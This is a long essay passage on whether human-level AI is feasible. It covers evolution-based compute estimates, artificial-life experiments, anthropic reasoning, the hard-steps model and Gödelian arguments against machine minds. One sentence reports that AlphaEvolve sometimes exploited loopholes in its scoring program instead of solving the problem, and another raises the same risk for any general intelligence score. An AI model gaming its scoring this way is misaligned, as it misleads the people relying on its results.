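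Some methods more efficient than evolution are already familiar. In a basic evolutionary algorithm, each candidate gets a single score, which doesn't show which of its parts to change. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which calculates whether raising or lowering each adjustable number in a neural network would reduce the error. This is far more informative than a single score when there are billions of numbers to adjust. Ahuja and Schmidt report that the researcher Marius Hobbhahn would give Cotra's evolution estimate a weight of only 3 per cent, because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient.

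Cotra assumed that better methods would reduce the computation needed for her evolutionary route by about 5 orders of magnitude by 2100, to 10^36 FLOP. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she expected AI training to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200 per cent. At that pace, a reduction of 5 orders of magnitude would take only ten or eleven years. But this progress was in training neural networks on data that people had collected, and nobody knows whether it would carry over to evolving minds from scratch.

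### What kind of world would the creatures need?

These totals cover only brains, not the world around them. Animals evolved in a physical environment that already existed, whereas programmers would have to simulate one. They can't easily avoid this by giving the creatures robot bodies. As Shulman and Bostrom note, robots in the real world can't run faster than real time, so repeating important steps in evolution could take millions of years.

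Ahuja and Schmidt collected several estimates of the extra computation, which differ widely. Nuño Sempere suggested the video game Minecraft as a possible benchmark. A computer that can run it comfortably performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, so running it for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10^41. At the other extreme, a blogger called Meandering Moose proposed simulating living things and their surroundings atom by atom, which would take 10^60 FLOP. That figure assumes 1 FLOP/s per atom, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is almost certainly too low.

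A single game of Minecraft would be crowded with 10^21 worms. Suppose instead that every 10-metre square of the Earth's surface had its own graphics card, running at 10^12 FLOP/s. The roughly 5 × 10^12 cards would together need 5 × 10^24 FLOP/s, half of what Cotra allowed for all the brains. Each card would serve 200 million worms, at 5,000 FLOP/s per worm. If every worm needed its own card, the total would rise to 10^49 FLOP.

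Ege Erdil tried to avoid the problem by starting from energy. He used Landauer's principle to calculate how much computation the sunlight reaching the Earth could support, then made large deductions for inefficiency. The result was 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of human brains and bodies, and got between 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40. But they acknowledge that this may not be enough to simulate the environment, because simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself.

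Shulman and Bostrom think a close copy of nature is unlikely to be the best place to evolve intelligence. An artificial world could reward abstract reasoning directly, without also selecting for fast reflexes or superb eyesight. They are probably right that the world need not be simulated atom by atom, since an animal can only respond to differences that its body can register. It is harder to say how simple the world could be. Jennifer Lin, another of Cotra's critics, adds that a rerun of evolution would need bodies to connect brains to the world, and a way of describing brains that is flexible enough to include the good ones, since selection cannot find designs that the description leaves out.

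### Digital organisms

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers lecture on machine intelligence in New York in 2009 and complained that Chalmers was confusing natural selection, artificial selection, physical evolution and evolution in a virtual world. Natural selection has no goal, and organisms leave more or fewer descendants. In artificial selection, a breeder decides which animals will reproduce. In a virtual world, a programmer also decides what the organisms are made of, how they can change and what they can do.

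The complaint is fair, because success with one kind of process doesn't guarantee success with another. Dog breeders turned wolves into dachshunds in a few thousand years, but they started with an animal that natural selection had already produced. In each process, though, things copy themselves or get copied, the copies vary, and some variants spread more than others. People can test, at least on a small scale, whether that is enough to produce intelligence in a computer.

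In 2003 Richard Lenski and three colleagues published one of the best-known tests. They used Avida, a virtual world with room for 3,600 organisms. Each organism was a short program that copied itself, with occasional errors. If it also carried out one of nine logical operations on numbers it received, it got extra processing time, which let it copy itself faster, and harder operations earned more time.

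The hardest of the nine operations was EQU, which compares two binary numbers and gives a 1 in every position where they agree. The organisms had only one basic logical instruction, and the shortest program for EQU the researchers knew of took 19 instructions. The ancestor of every population could copy itself but could not do any of the operations.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, where only EQU earned a reward, it never evolved. In the successful populations, EQU evolved from simpler operations that were useful in their own right. No particular simpler operation was essential, and some of the mutations along the way harmed the organism when they first appeared.

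This is good evidence that selection in a computer can produce something far too complicated to arise by chance in a single step. It also shows how much the outcome depends on the environment, since the same process failed without rewards for easier tasks. The researchers chose those tasks and wrote an ancestor that could already reproduce. EQU is also far simpler than anything a worm does.

### Why artificial evolution levels off

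Life on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years, and researchers have tried to reproduce this open-ended evolution in computers. An early attempt was Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Its programs competed for memory and processing time rather than working through a list of tasks, and those that copied themselves well survived.

Ray started with an 80-instruction program. Parasites with only 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the ability to copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying code. Hosts that resisted the parasites appeared next, followed by programs that exploited the parasites in turn. Ray had planned none of this. But later changes mostly made copying shorter and quicker, and new kinds of behaviour stopped appearing.

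In 1998 Mark Bedau and colleagues proposed a statistical test for this. They measured how fast new and lasting adaptations accumulate, and found continuing growth in the fossil record but not in the artificial systems they examined. Alastair Channon later reported that Geb, a virtual world he had created, passed the test. But its creatures remained very simple, so passing may not require anything like the creativity of life on Earth.

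The levelling off probably has several causes. A simple world offers a limited number of ways to survive and reproduce, and once the organisms have found them, they have nothing more to gain. In Avida, for example, a population that could do all nine operations had no further task to learn. The programming language may not allow the organisms to become much more complex. The experiments also have only thousands of organisms, whereas nature has 10^19 insects.

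One remedy is to let the challenges evolve too. In 2019 Rui Wang and colleagues built POET, in which simulated two-legged walkers learn to cross obstacle courses while the courses mutate. The program keeps courses that are neither too easy nor too hard, and sometimes moves a walker from one course to another. POET produced walkers that could cross courses too difficult to learn by training on them directly. But it could only make courses from gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground, and it eventually ran short of new challenges. A 2020 version with more varied terrain kept producing new challenges for longer.

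A richer world can postpone the levelling off, so it is not a fixed limit, but nobody has yet eliminated it. Computing power is therefore not the only thing missing. Somebody also has to build a world in which greater intelligence remains an advantage at every stage from the first crude nervous system to human intelligence, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

### Evolving computer code

The most useful results have come from systems that combine evolution with language models. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps a collection of programs and automatically scores each one on a task. It gives some of the better programs to a language model and prompts it to improve them. It then scores the new programs and repeats the process.

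AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard approach, which is based on a method from 1969. Its developers also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. A scheduling rule it discovered recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

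Later that year the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It usually rediscovered the best known solution and sometimes found a better one, but it sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring program instead of solving the problem. In another 2025 project, called the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming assistant repeatedly rewrote its own code, and versions that did well became the parents of new ones. Its score on a test of programming in several languages rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, although its underlying language model stayed the same.

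These systems show that a search can need far fewer attempts than blind evolution. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's 2023 predecessor, needed millions of suggestions from its language model for a typical problem, while AlphaEvolve needed thousands. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, from September 2025, found a record arrangement of 26 circles in a square after about 150 attempts.

But they make these savings by starting with a language model that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and code. Its suggestions are educated guesses, whereas natural mutations are blind. A sceptic can reasonably say that such a system borrows human intelligence and doesn't show that evolution could produce it from nothing. That matters little for building human-level AI, since engineers can borrow whatever they like, but it makes AlphaEvolve weak evidence on whether a rerun of evolution would work.

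The systems also need a task that a program can score. Counting multiplications is easy, but no one has a score for general intelligence that could guide a population from simple programs to human level without the programs exploiting a loophole. Natural selection needed no such score, because it depended on which organisms survived and reproduced. The only evidence that this process can produce human-level intelligence is that it did so once, on Earth.

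## Correcting the evolutionary case for luck

Evolution produced human-level intelligence on Earth, but we can't infer from this how often it would do so elsewhere, because anyone who asks must already live on a planet where it happened. Shulman and Bostrom compare a case where human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with one where it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. In both cases, every evolved civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet.

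This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes produce anyone to observe them. It doesn't affect every trait. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with the sonar that bats and dolphins use. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth is evidence that it isn't. We can't draw the same inference from the presence of intelligence, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where it had evolved.

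The evolutionary argument assumes that intelligence was not very hard for evolution to produce. To judge that premise, we need a rule for what we can infer from our own existence. Philosophers have proposed two main rules, which lead to very different conclusions.

### Ten rooms or a thousand

Shulman and Bostrom explain the rules with a story. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into another room. You know all this, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

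According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, which is the group you count yourself as belonging to. Here it is everyone in the rooms. Before you see your number, heads and tails each have a probability of 1/2. After heads, you are certain to be in one of the first ten rooms. After tails, your chance of being there is only 10 in 1,000, or 1/100. So the two ways of getting a low number have these probabilities:

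- heads and a low number: 1/2 × 1 = 1/2
- tails and a low number: 1/2 × 1/100 = 1/200

Given your low number, the probability of heads is 1/2 divided by the sum of 1/2 and 1/200, which is 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so before you see your number you should consider tails a hundred times as likely as heads. The low number then favours heads by the same factor, so the two cancel and the probability of heads is 1/2.

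In the evolutionary case, planets take the place of the rooms. Under SSA, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or nearly impossible. Our existence therefore doesn't change the odds between those two possibilities. SSA does let us learn from sonar. If we thought it equally likely that 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets with observers have sonar, finding it on Earth would raise the probability of the second view to 100/101, by the same calculation as before.

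If intelligence evolves easily, there should be about 10^1000 times as many planets with people like us as there would be if it doesn't, so under SIA our existence multiplies the odds in favour of easy evolution by 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all the biological evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as likely, a believer in SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve.

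However, SIA doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. It counts observers whose experiences match ours, and we live on an old planet with no sign of aliens. If intelligence appeared quickly almost everywhere, few civilisations would be in that position.

### What each rule costs

SIA would settle the matter in favour of the evolutionary argument, but it has strange consequences. Suppose physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts SIA could tell them the experiment is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true. This is known as the problem of the presumptuous philosopher. SIA also implies that if there is any nonzero probability that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, then it certainly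 does. A defender can answer that infinity causes trouble for many rules of probability, but the presumptuous philosopher problem arises even when the number of observers is finite.

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) show how the same trouble arises under a related rule. They imagine Alice, who has spent her life in a jail cell and knows nothing about astronomy. She at first thinks that the chance of life arising on a suitable planet could be of any order of magnitude, from minute to near certain. The rule multiplies the probability of each value by the value itself, because more life means more chances for someone exactly like Alice to exist. Without looking outside her cell, she becomes 99.9 per cent sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand.

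SSA has problems too, and many people reject it because it leads to the Doomsday argument. In the story of the rooms, a low number is evidence that there are few rooms. By the same reasoning, a low place in the order of human births is evidence that there will be few humans. Brewer and colleagues put that place at about 50 billion for people alive today. SSA then multiplies our earlier odds of a total of 100 billion humans, rather than 100 trillion, by a thousand. SIA avoids this conclusion because it gives more weight to larger populations, which exactly cancels the effect.

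SSA also depends on the reference class. If the class includes only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, you learn nothing about the coin from your room number, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. Their condition would exclude this class because it leaves out the people in the other 990 rooms.

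Their own proposal combines the probability that someone like Alice exists with the probability of picking her from all the observers there are. Suppose that there are N suitable planets and that observers arise on each with probability p. The proposal then makes Alice's existence evidence only that there are some observers somewhere, which has a probability of

1 − (1 − p)^N.

This is close to 1 if p is much larger than 1/N, and close to 0 if p is much smaller. Our existence is therefore evidence against values of p far below 1/N, but it gives us little reason to favor any one of the remaining values over another.

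Suppose observers arise on only one planet in 10^1000. If the universe had 10^24 planets, roughly as many as some estimates give for the part we can see, the chance of any observers at all would be about 10^-976. In a universe of that size, our existence would be overwhelming evidence against such low odds. SSA alone leaves out this evidence because it takes the existence of observers for granted. But nobody knows how far the universe extends, and it may be infinite. Even with only 10^24 planets, odds of one in 10^20 would be compatible with our existence.

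The physicist Brandon Carter made a similar argument about the origin of life. He held that life on Earth is no evidence of how easily life begins, since we were bound to find it here. According to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), Daniel Whitmire replies that we should ask how likely the evidence was before it occurred. On that view, life on Earth is evidence that life begins easily. This seems right if the evidence is that life exists at all, but less convincing if it is that life exists on this planet in particular, because we would have said the same about whichever planet we came from.

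SIA already gives the premise all the support it needs. But nobody has settled which rule is correct, so it makes sense to look for evidence that would count even under SSA.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Observers have to find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they don't have to find it anywhere else. When unrelated animals evolve a similar ability independently, which biologists call convergent evolution, the selection effect doesn't explain the extra cases. Shulman and Bostrom discuss three lineages:

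| Animal | Last ancestor shared with humans | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus | at least 560 million years ago | memory, visual communication, tool use |
| Crows and ravens | about 300 million years ago | making tools, deceiving rivals about hidden food |
| Elephants | about 100 million years ago | tool use, number sense, recognising themselves in mirrors |

The ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, although nobody had trained her to.

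Complex learning and tool use appeared several times on Earth, which would not have happened if they had required a one-in-10^1000 accident. Their repeated appearance is good evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck. That step covers much of what AI engineers would need to reproduce.

But these animals' intelligence may not scale. A chess program can beat every human player, yet nobody can make it generally intelligent by enlarging it. An octopus brain might likewise work well for an octopus but be a poor starting point for anything smarter. Shulman sees three main possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a flatworm-like ancestor. There may be a very unlikely step between crows or chimpanzees and us. Or the luck may have come early, if the common ancestor happened to have a kind of nervous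 system that evolution could develop into much larger minds.

That last possibility is hard to rule out, because all these animals inherited the same basic equipment. Eyes have evolved many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and octopuses, flies and people share some of the genes that control how eyes develop. Similarly, the intelligence of these animals could depend on a lucky feature of early neurons that they all inherited from one ancestor. They may also have benefited from the same accidents in Earth's history. The asteroid that killed off most of the dinosaurs opened the way for modern mammals and birds, so it may have helped elephants and crows as well as us.

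Only one species has reached human-level intelligence. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the last stretch is hard, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans have taken over the niche of the tool-using animal and driven many other species to extinction, perhaps including the Neanderthals.

Recent work on birds helps show how independent these cases are. Much of a mammal's higher thinking takes place in the neocortex, a sheet of tissue with six layers, while the corresponding part of a bird's brain consists mostly of clusters of cells. In 2025 Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared the development of sensory circuits in chicks, geckos and mice. Neurons that do similar jobs in the different animals formed at different times and in different regions of the embryonic brain, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately.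 The bird and mammal structures still sometimes resemble each other closely. *Conscious birds* describes the discovery of cortex-like layers and columns in birds, though only in the areas that process the senses.

The cell types that make up the circuits, however, seem to be very old. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* reports that vertebrates with very different brain layouts share deeply conserved cell populations, and that biologists still disagree about how the layouts evolved. Crows are intelligent without a neocortex, so the neocortex is unlikely to be the lucky accident on which intelligence depended. The shared cell types might be that accident, and comparing birds with mammals can't show how hard they were to evolve, because both groups have them.

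### How unlikely steps would be spaced

The Earth is about 4.6 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for about another billion, so intelligence took nearly as long to evolve as the planet had available. In 1983 Carter found this suspicious, because he could see no connection between the pace of evolution and the lifetime of the Sun. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. It would be a coincidence if it typically took about as long as a planet stays habitable. Carter therefore concluded that it typically takes far longer, and that we live on one of the rare planets where it evolved in time.

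Brandon Carter proposed that evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time".

The economist Robin Hanson used lock picking to show what to expect when you hear only about successes. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost everyone fails. Among those who succeed, the two easiest locks open quickly, as usual, but the other three all take roughly the same time. Even a lock that took a million years on average would typically open in 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts, because anyone who spent much longer on it would have run out of time.

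Suppose that n steps must occur in order within a window of length T, and that each has a tiny, constant chance of happening per year once the previous one is complete. Among the rare planets that complete every step, any set of dates in the right order is about as likely as any other, as if n points had been dropped at random on a line of length T. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps, including the ones before the first point and after the last. The gaps are statistically alike, so each has an average length of T/(n + 1).

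For the Earth, T is about 5.6 billion years. With five hard steps, the average gap should be 5.6/6, or about 0.93 billion years, and the last step should come about 4.7 billion years after the planet formed. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) surveys the candidates for these steps. The most popular are the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These came an average of 0.84 billion years apart, and we appeared about 4.6 billion years after the Earth formed.

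The match, though impressive, is weaker evidence than it seems. Random points are often far from evenly spaced, so a worse match would also have been consistent with the model. Some researchers have also used even spacing as a criterion for choosing candidates.

The model is more useful for limiting the number of hard steps. About four-fifths of the habitable period had passed when humans appeared. If n hard steps occur at random times within that period, the chance that they all fall in the first four-fifths is 0.8^n, which is 21 per cent for seven steps and about 1 per cent for twenty. Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom also infer, with high confidence, that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

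But the spacing doesn't show how hard each step was. Five steps with odds of one in 10^200 each would make intelligence as rare as one planet in 10^1000, yet they would produce the same average gaps as five steps with odds of one in a thousand each. The model can also miss some kinds of bad luck. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but nearly always in a form that can never support human-level intelligence, and that the first form to appear crowds out all others. Intelligence would then be extremely rare, but the dates on the planets where it did evolve would look normal.

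### Was evolution waiting for oxygen?

Carter wrote that it was hard to think of any reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues think geologists can easily give one. For roughly the first half of Earth's history, the air contained almost no oxygen. Judging by the highest places where people live permanently, humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only the last 400 million years or so. Fires in the open air need about 88 per cent. On this account, humans appeared late because Earth could not have supported them earlier, and there may have been no hard steps.

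Mills and colleagues also question whether something that happened only once must have been unlikely. The first organisms to evolve an ability can fill the available space and prevent other organisms from evolving it too. Others may have evolved the same ability and died out without leaving a trace. The ancestors of plants gained the ability to photosynthesise by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably not know about them.

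This is a good reply to Carter's argument because it provides the delay he could not imagine. It doesn't refute the hard-steps model, and Mills and colleagues don't claim that it does. The oxygen came from living things, so if oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a stroke of luck, the long delay depended on luck too.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two ideas. He thinks unlikely biological events set off environmental changes that then took hundreds of millions of years. About half a billion years may have passed between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the rise of oxygen in the air, and more than a billion between the first complex cells and the spread of large animals. Subtracting 1.5 billion years of such delays from the 5.6-billion-year window leaves 4.1 billion years for chance to operate. About a billion of those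 years remain, so the window fits roughly four gaps of that length, which implies three hard steps. Watson's fuller calculation gives two or three.

Telescope observations may eventually show which view is right. Watson expects astronomers to find planets with atmospheres like that of the early Earth, but probably none with the oxygen-rich air that came later. If Mills and colleagues are right, both kinds of atmosphere should be common among Earth-like planets with life.

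The strength of the evolutionary argument depends heavily on which steps required luck. If Watson's best candidates are correct, those steps were photosynthesis and complex cells, neither of which a computer needs. A hard step in the evolution of brains would be more worrying for engineers. Clever animals evolved repeatedly, which makes a hard step unlikely between the first simple brains and crows, but doesn't make one unlikely before or after that.

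### Finding a mind and copying one

If intelligence evolves on only one living planet in 10^1000, a programmer who simulated evolution would have to repeat the simulation about 10^1000 times to expect one success. At Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP per run, this blind search would take about 10^1041 FLOP, which is hopelessly impractical. Engineers might find a much better way to search, but they could no longer argue that the problem must be manageable because evolution solved it.

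None of this affects whether a human-level mind can exist, because one example proves that it can, and none of it makes an existing mind harder to copy. Opening a safe with a twenty-digit combination by trial and error could take longer than the age of the universe, but anyone who finds the combination written down can open it in a minute. Human brains are working examples of whatever evolution found, and researchers can study them without repeating the search. Brains may be very difficult to understand, but that difficulty doesn't depend on how likely intelligence was to evolve.

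## Testing a limit drawn from Gödel's theorem and physics

The most famous attempt to prove that machines must always fall short of people starts from the incompleteness theorems Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Every machine of a certain kind provably fails at one precise task, and critics and defenders of the argument disagree about whether people can do it.

### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof stated precisely enough for a computer to check whether any proposed proof follows them. It is consistent if it never allows proofs of both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that, for every consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, some true statement about whole numbers has no proof in F.

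To find that statement, Gödel turned formulas into numbers. Suppose the symbol 0 has the code 1 and the symbol = has the code 2. The formula 0 = 0 then has the codes 1, 2, 1. Using these as powers of successive primes gives the single number 2^1 × 3^2 × 5^1 = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it has a number too. Checking a proof is mechanical, so "y is the number of a proof in F of formula number x" is a claim about the arithmetic of x and y, which a formula of F can express.

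Gödel then wrote a formula with a blank in it, roughly "There is no proof in F of the sentence you get by filling the blank in formula number __ with that formula's own number." This formula also has a number, m. Putting m in the blank produces a complete sentence, G. The sentence that G describes is formula m with m in the blank, which is G itself. So G is true exactly when G has no proof in F.

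Suppose G had a proof in F. That proof would have a number, and a calculation in F could confirm that the number belongs to a proof of G. That calculation would amount to a proof that G is false, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, G has no proof in F, so G is true.

The second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind contains no proof of its own consistency. The reasoning in the last paragraph can be carried out inside F, so F contains a proof of "if F is consistent, then G". If F also contained a proof of its own consistency, it would contain a proof of G, which a consistent F does not. The logician Solomon Feferman states both theorems exactly in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995), a review of a book by Roger Penrose. He notes that G also implies that F is consistent, so a person who knows that G is true has to know something equivalent to the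 consistency of F.

### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought these theorems proved that minds are not machines. In outline, the argument of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, runs as follows:

1. A machine has a finite number of parts and of kinds of operation. Someone could write down its starting assumptions as axioms and its operations as rules, so the arithmetical statements that it produces as true are the theorems of a formal system.
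2. If that system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. The machine therefore cannot do everything that the person's mind can do. The same is true of any other machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Lucas considered three ways to repair the machine and argued that none would work. Adding the missing sentence as an axiom creates a new machine with its own Gödel sentence. A machine that kept adding such sentences automatically would still need a finite rule for generating them, so Gödel's method would apply to the enlarged system. He thought random choices would not help either, because a machine that picked its statements at random would be a poor imitation of an intelligent person.

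Lucas also had a good answer to Turing's point that beating one machine does not mean beating all machines at once. If the mind is a machine, it is some particular machine, so Lucas only needs a way to show, for whichever machine his opponent names, that the mind is not that one.

Even if the argument worked, it would prove less than it seems to. Lucas granted that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect, and that people could build a machine to simulate any given piece of mind-like behaviour. He described the question a machine cannot answer as rather niggling, even trivial. A system that matched people at everything except seeing that one enormous arithmetical sentence is true would surely still be human-level AI. The argument matters only if this failure is a symptom of a wider one. Penrose (1996) thinks it is. In his view, machines lack understanding, and sensitive enough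 questioning would eventually reveal this in most computers.

### Do people know that the system is consistent?

Most critics object to Lucas's third step. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true if F is consistent. F can also prove this conditional, so a person who knows nothing more has no advantage over the machine. To know that G is true, the person must also know that F is consistent, and nobody has shown that people know this about whatever system describes their own minds. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

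Consistency can be hard to establish even for systems that mathematicians designed. Gottlob Frege built a system meant to derive arithmetic from pure logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Most of today's mathematics can be carried out in a later system, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. Stefan O'Rear, a programmer, has designed a Turing machine with 748 states that stops only if this system is inconsistent. Mathematicians are confident that it will run for ever, partly because the axioms seem true and nobody has found a contradiction in about a century, and an AI could have the same grounds for confidence.

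Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, so such a machine could produce its Gödel sentence, along with every falsehood. Lucas replied that people do contradict themselves, but they treat contradictions as mistakes and withdraw one of the conflicting claims when they notice. He also thought a mind could reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds, because Gödel's second theorem rules out only a formal proof inside the system.

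This is a fair description of people, but resolving to remove contradictions is not the same as knowing that none are left. Machines can correct themselves too. For example, a program asked whether another program ever stops could first answer "runs for ever", then run that program and switch to "stops" if it stops. The first program would change its answer at most once, and its final answer would always be correct, though nobody could be sure in every case that an answer was final.

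No formal system has all these final answers as its theorems, because that would solve the halting problem, so Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them. Lucas claimed that a fallible, self-correcting machine would still be subject to Gödel's results, but this holds only if its corrections leave a set of statements that a formal system could generate. Putnam (1995), reviewing Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, makes the general point that mathematicians sometimes change their minds about what they have proved, and that Gödel's theorem doesn't cover programs that do the same.

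In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf worked out that Lucas's reasoning supports only the conclusion that, if I am a machine, I cannot both know exactly which machine I am and prove that its mathematical output is consistent. I could still be a machine whose program is too complicated for me to identify. The logician Timothy Carlson later proved that, under standard assumptions about knowledge, it is consistent for an idealised knower of arithmetic to be a machine and to know that it is one, so long as it does not know which machine it is.

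### Penrose's attempt to close the gap

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose started from a more cautious conclusion than Lucas's, that human mathematicians do not discover truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning that it produces only truths. To avoid disputes about infinite sets, he restricted his argument to claims that a particular computation never stops. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts the conclusion but says it does not threaten AI, since mathematicians might be using a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound.

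Penrose found that possibility implausible. He argued that any such algorithm corresponds to a set of axioms and rules, and that we would surely recognise the axioms as true and would not rely on rules we found dubious. But the algorithm might simulate a whole brain, and Chalmers points out that the corresponding rules could be about as complicated as the brain itself. Putnam imagines the program printed as a volume the size of the New York telephone book. A reader might be able to check every proof it produced and still not know whether it would ever produce a bad one.

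In his 1996 reply to nine critics, Penrose allowed that such an algorithm was logically possible but called it very far-fetched, because natural selection would have had to equip our ancestors for mathematics far beyond what they needed. He thinks it more likely that selection favoured a general, non-computational quality of understanding. Selection plausibly did favour something general, but general abilities can be computational. For example, long multiplication is an algorithm, and someone who learns it to work out prices can use it on numbers larger than any price.

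Penrose also accepts that mathematicians make mistakes. He is concerned with an ideal, what people could come to see in principle, and asks how computers could strive towards an ideal that no computer can reach. The self-correcting program shows one way, since it is an ordinary program whose answers settle on the values of the halting function, which no program computes. Putnam adds that the program of an actual mathematician's brain would be quite different from an ideal mathematician's. An ideal that no program captures is therefore hardly a problem for physics.

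Penrose had another argument, which most of his critics overlooked. It avoids the question of whether anyone could inspect F and see that it is sound:

1. Suppose that F captures every method of mathematical proof open to me. Call this supposition "I am F".
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. Adding a true statement to a sound system keeps it sound, so F′, which is F with "I am F" added, is also sound.
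3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true.
4. I reached this conclusion by using my own methods and the supposition that I am F, which are exactly what F′ contains. So F′ should be able to prove it.
5. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove it. The supposition was false, and I am not F.

Chalmers considers this argument much better than the earlier ones, but thinks it is wrong about which assumption leads to the contradiction. He shows that a contradiction arises even without assuming that F captures my reasoning. Anna, a hypothetical mathematician, is certain that she never believes a contradiction. She can draw logical conclusions, and whenever she believes something, she can tell that she believes it. Gödel's method yields a sentence, S, that is true exactly when Anna does not believe S.

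S is the sentence "Anna doesn't believe S." Anna reasons that if she believed S, she would also believe that she believed it, and so would believe that S was false. She is certain that she never believes a contradiction, so she concludes that she doesn't believe S. But that makes S true, so she now believes it. This reasoning applies whether or not Anna is a computer. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound, but cannot be unassailably certain of it.

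Penrose replied that the contradiction comes from letting Anna have certified beliefs about everything. His argument restricts them to claims that a computation never stops. He describes an imaginary reasoner that gives verdicts only on such claims and is always right. It can privately believe in its own soundness without contradiction, because it gives no verdict on the paradoxical sentence.

This is a reasonable defence against Anna's paradox, but Penrose's argument also uses the supposition "I am F", which is not a claim that a computation never stops. Making the argument rigorous requires a theory of truth and of what people can prove. According to *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument. The paper constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but calls the result implausible because it relies on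 a pathological feature of that theory.

Some people who doubt that the mind is a computer also reject these arguments. Feferman finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible. He says that mathematicians reach proofs through insight, experience and inspired guesses, and he doubts that machines can share the understanding this requires. (Recent AI results in mathematics are relevant to that doubt.) But he thinks that Penrose's argument does nothing to support it. He also argues that people can recognise a system as consistent without seeing that all its axioms are true. Logicians have often shown that one system is consistent if another is, and the other system may rest on assumptions that are easier to accept.

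### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more careful than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about whether equations have whole-number solutions are absolutely unsolvable. "Absolutely unsolvable" means that no proof the human mind can conceive would settle them.

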